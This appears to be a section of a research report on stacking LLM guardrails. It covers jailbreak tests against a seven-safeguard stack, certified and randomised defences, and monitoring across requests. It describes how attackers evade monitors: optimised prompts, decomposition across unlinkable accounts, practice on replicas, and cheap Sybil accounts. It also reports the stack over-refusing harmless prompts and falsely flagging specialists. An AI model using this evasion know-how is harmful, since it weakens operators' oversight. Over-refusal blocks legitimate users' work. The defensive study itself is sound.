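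Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. It is 1% with no correlation, 2.8% with a correlation of 0.2, and 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

Unlike missed attacks, false alarms do less harm when two guardrails share them. If each guardrail blocks 0.05% of harmless traffic, the pair blocks 0.05% when the false alarms coincide completely and 0.1% when they never do. A guardrail is therefore best paired with one that misses different attacks but raises the same false alarms.

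Independence is hard to achieve, partly because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrongly on one large set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and more accurate models agreed more often too. Those were general-purpose models answering ordinary questions, but Karne found that guardrails and probes also often miss the same requests.

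#### A stack of seven safeguards

The formula applies to whatever inputs reach both guardrails, but an attacker can search for inputs that fool both. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked a complete stack as well as its parts. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old open model that is easy to jailbreak. The attacker knew which defences were in place and tried 100 harmful requests, three times each.

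| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guardrail classifier alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |
| The six others, without the classifier | 57% |
| The best of those six alone | 65% |

The classifier, an LLM with 8 billion parameters, provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six safeguards made a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the classifier, the six together did better than any one of them, but not as well as their separate results had suggested. The attacker succeeded on 57% of requests, though only 47% had got past each of the six individually. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

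One reason is that several safeguards blocked few or no prompts. Of 800 attack prompts, the classifier blocked 786, while four of the other safeguards blocked 30, 7, 0 and 0. The two that blocked nothing couldn't catch attacks that another safeguard missed, however different their mechanisms were.

The safeguard that blocked 30 was a linear probe on the model's middle layer. In a separate comparison, it blocked 89% of harmful requests as written but none of 100 that an attacker had optimised. On Llama 2 7B, a similar probe blocked 49% of the optimised requests. These results weaken the general claim that probes are harder to fool than separate classifiers. But these probes were simpler than Anthropic's and the models are old, so a better probe might resist attacks better.

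Alotaibi and Ahmed did not find that dissimilar safeguards share blind spots. Two runs of the same attack on the unguarded model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier than others to get answered. A tester who doesn't compare the safeguards' correlation with that of the unguarded model could mistake easy requests for a shared weakness.

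The classifier's 3% attack success rate also depended on the attack used. A different method got past the classifier on 19% of requests with a thirtieth of the search budget.

#### The cost of more layers

The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, while the unguarded model refused 8. On another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the full stack refused 398 of 400. It would refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic, but no operator could accept these rates for specialists.

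Testing the safeguards separately would have missed some of the false positives. Of the 100 prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard running on its own, and the combination refused another 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change the prompt or the way the main model answers, which affects the safeguards that run afterwards. An operator therefore has to measure both attack success and false positives on the assembled system.

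*GuardrailAgent* (2026) combines several detectors, one of which compares each prompt with a store of known attacks. When the researchers reworded attacks so that they wouldn't match the stored ones, that detector caught fewer of them, but the whole system caught at least as many as before. The rewording targeted only that detector, so the result doesn't show how well the system would stop someone trying to get past all of its detectors.

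### Randomised and certified methods

A *randomised* defence makes several slightly altered copies of a message, judges each copy, and takes a vote. The idea is that an attacker usually tunes the wording precisely, so random changes may stop it from fooling the classifier while leaving the request recognisable.

One of the seven safeguards in the stack ran the main model on four copies of the prompt, each with about 10% of the characters changed. It reduced the success rate of a fixed attack, which added the same text to every request, from 32% to 5%. It reduced the success rate of the adaptive attack, whose prompts read like ordinary sentences, only from 74% to 65%. The safeguard also raised refusals of the 100 harmless look-alike prompts from 8% to 20%, and the operator had to pay for several runs of the main model.

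#### What a certificate guarantees

A *certified* method adds a proof that no change in a defined set can alter the verdict on one particular message.

Suppose a guardrail checks random selections of ten words from a 100-word message and blocks the message if it flags most of them. It flags 80% of the selections. An attacker who replaces three words can affect only the selections that contain at least one of those words, about 27% of the total. Even if all of these changed from "flag" to "allow", the guardrail would still flag about 53% and block the message. Replacing four words could affect 35% of selections and leave only 45% flagged. The certificate therefore covers up to three replaced words.

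Within that limit, the guarantee holds against any attacker, whatever they know about the guardrail. But it does not cover a fourth replacement or, in this example, any added words. It also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, not that it was right. If the guardrail wrongly allows a harmful message, a certificate can prove that it will also allow slightly altered versions.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten words from 100, so a real system has to estimate the 80% from a sample. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and one message may need hundreds of runs of the classifier. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) identify two main problems with existing methods. They need too much computation, and the limits they guarantee are smaller than the changes the model could really withstand. *CluCERT* discards random versions that have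 lost the original meaning, and reports less computation and larger guaranteed limits for changes such as replacing words with synonyms.

#### Why small edits do not cover rewording

People can express the same request in different words. "You have won a prize" and "Your ticket came first in our draw" mean much the same to the victim of a scam, but a certificate that covers replacing three words in the first sentence does not cover the second.

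Extending the limit to cover such rewordings would create another problem, because a small edit can also reverse the meaning. "How do I prevent a poisoning?" and "How do I cause a poisoning?" differ by one word, and a guardrail should treat them differently. In image recognition, a tiny change to every pixel almost never turns a cat into a dog, so it makes sense to require the same verdict for all nearby images. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that nobody has found an equally meaningful and workable definition of "nearby" for text.

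Kezins and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by certifying regions of a classifier's internal representation, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. They drew a box around the points that represented known harmful texts, then checked whether the classifier would flag every point in the box.

The check is quick because the classifier's last step is linear. Suppose it multiplies one number by 2, subtracts a second number, and flags anything above zero. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 in the box and the second from 0 to 4, the lowest possible result is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. The classifier would allow that point, so the box fails. If the second number ranged only from 0 to 1, the lowest result would be 1 and the box would pass.

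The researchers tested three toxic-language classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Every box contained a point that the classifier would allow. A looser, probabilistic version of the method models where harmful texts usually fall. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it gave coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

The failures do not prove that real prompts could evade the classifiers, because a box can include combinations of numbers that no real text produces, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points they found back into prompts. Even a successful certificate for the Llama classifier would have covered only 23% of the harmful texts that the researchers had held back, because the rest lay outside its box. An attacker would also try to write a request whose representation lies outside the certified region,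 as the optimised prompts did when they fooled the probe on Vicuna.

### Monitoring across requests

The defences above all judge one message or conversation at a time. *Batch-level monitoring* looks for patterns across many requests, making use of the many failed attempts that usually precede a successful attack. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues recommend it in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* because their automated attack was hard to stop in any single interaction but triggered many flags during development.

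Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed *stateful detection* for image classifiers in 2020, before chatbots had guardrails. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier often sends it long runs of nearly identical images, so a detector that stores recent queries can flag the similarity even if each image looks normal. In 2023, Feng and colleagues warned that such defences were not yet secure. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a similar approach for text, in which operators look for close variants of requests that the system has already refused and for sudden changes in what a user seems to want.

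#### How much ten flags prove

Suppose a guardrail has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and an honest user sends 1,000 harmless requests. The guardrail would flag 0.5 of them on average (1,000 × 0.0005). If the flags are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in six billion, so ten flags would be overwhelming evidence that the account was not behaving like an ordinary user's.

But false alarms are often not independent, because a person tends to ask similar kinds of questions. Suppose a toxicologist's work leads the guardrail to flag 1% of their harmless requests. The table shows the chance that each user gets a given number of flags in 1,000 requests.

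| Flags on the account | Ordinary user | Toxicologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 or more | 0.02% | 97% |
| 10 or more | 1 in 6 billion | 54% |

If a service has 100 such specialists and ten attackers among a million users, a rule that suspends accounts at ten flags will suspend about 54 specialists and at most ten attackers. This kind of difference between users is realistic, since the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected blocked legitimate security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. A user can also collect ten flags by resending one wrongly blocked question ten times.

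An operator can reduce the harm by counting near-identical requests once, comparing specialists with other specialists, and having a person review an account before suspending it. Each of these steps takes staff time or makes attacks slightly easier.

#### Tests with linked accounts

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor on simulated users who had each sent 10 to 400 requests. The monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had an LLM judge them together. It performed better than a monitor that kept only the latest requests, because a harmful request was kept however many harmless ones followed.

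With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, perhaps because a larger model is better at connecting scattered requests. The monitor needs fairly little extra compute, since it adds one run of the judge to each new request. The false-positive rate still rose sharply when attackers mixed in many harmless requests.

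An AUC of 0.86 still leaves 14% of pairs in the wrong order, which is far too many for automatic bans on a service with millions of honest users. Even a much better ranking doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), one monitor was tested on 582 pairs of matching conversations, one in which the main model complied with a harmful request and one in which it refused. The monitor scored the compliant conversation higher in 561 pairs, but at its chosen threshold it also flagged 79% of the refusals.

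#### Tests with accounts that nobody can link

Monitoring by account depends on the operator knowing which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who splits a harmful task into individually acceptable requests and sends them from separate accounts, so that the operator doesn't know they come from the same person.

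They prove that the operator can't always detect when one person splits a task across several accounts. Three accounts that each ask for one part of a task might belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. If the operator sees exactly the same traffic in both cases, any monitor has to respond to both in the same way, however intelligent it is.

Sun and colleagues used 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They required a monitor to block at most 1% of the harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within these limits. On families of tasks that the defences had not seen, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt per request and every time with two.

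Even a monitor with exact information on what each request contributed to a harmful task had to block 22% of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack. A hypothetical monitor that also had information on which answers went to the same person stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

Retries made attacks harder to stop even in cases that favoured the defender. When honest users' requests came from recognisable, long-standing groups and the attacker's came from new accounts, an ideal monitor could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests, but only if the attacker never retried. With a similarly strict limit on false blocks, attacks succeeded 37% of the time within two attempts and 92% within sixteen.

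These results are probably too pessimistic about defending against an attacker who is searching for a way past a guardrail, because the guardrail flags some of that attacker's requests, whereas Sun and colleagues studied requests that look harmless. But the attacker can spread the requests over many accounts. If a search triggers 5,000 flags and the operator suspends each account after ten flags, the attacker needs 500 accounts. At $5 each, they would cost $2,500, which a determined group could afford. Requiring a verified identity for each account would make the attack much harder, but it would also exclude some honest users and reduce everyone's privacy.

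#### The limit set by replicas

Monitoring can detect only the attempts that reach the target, so its value against an attacker who has practised on a replica depends on how well the attack transfers.

Suppose the operator suspends an account at its tenth flag, every failed attempt triggers a flag, and the attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the suspension is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

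| Chance that each attempt works on the target | Chance of success before the tenth flag |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 97% |

An attacker with a poor replica will probably lose the account before the attack succeeds. If the replica is very good, the account may have only two or three flags when the attack succeeds, which is not unusual for a specialist. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack implies a success rate of roughly 1% per attempt. At that rate, a limit of ten flags would stop about nine in ten attackers who had only one account.

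Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, further questions may trigger no flags, so counting flags won't reveal its use. An operator who keeps records can search them again after learning about the method or improving the guardrail. This can identify the account and show what the attacker learned, but it can't take back the answers.
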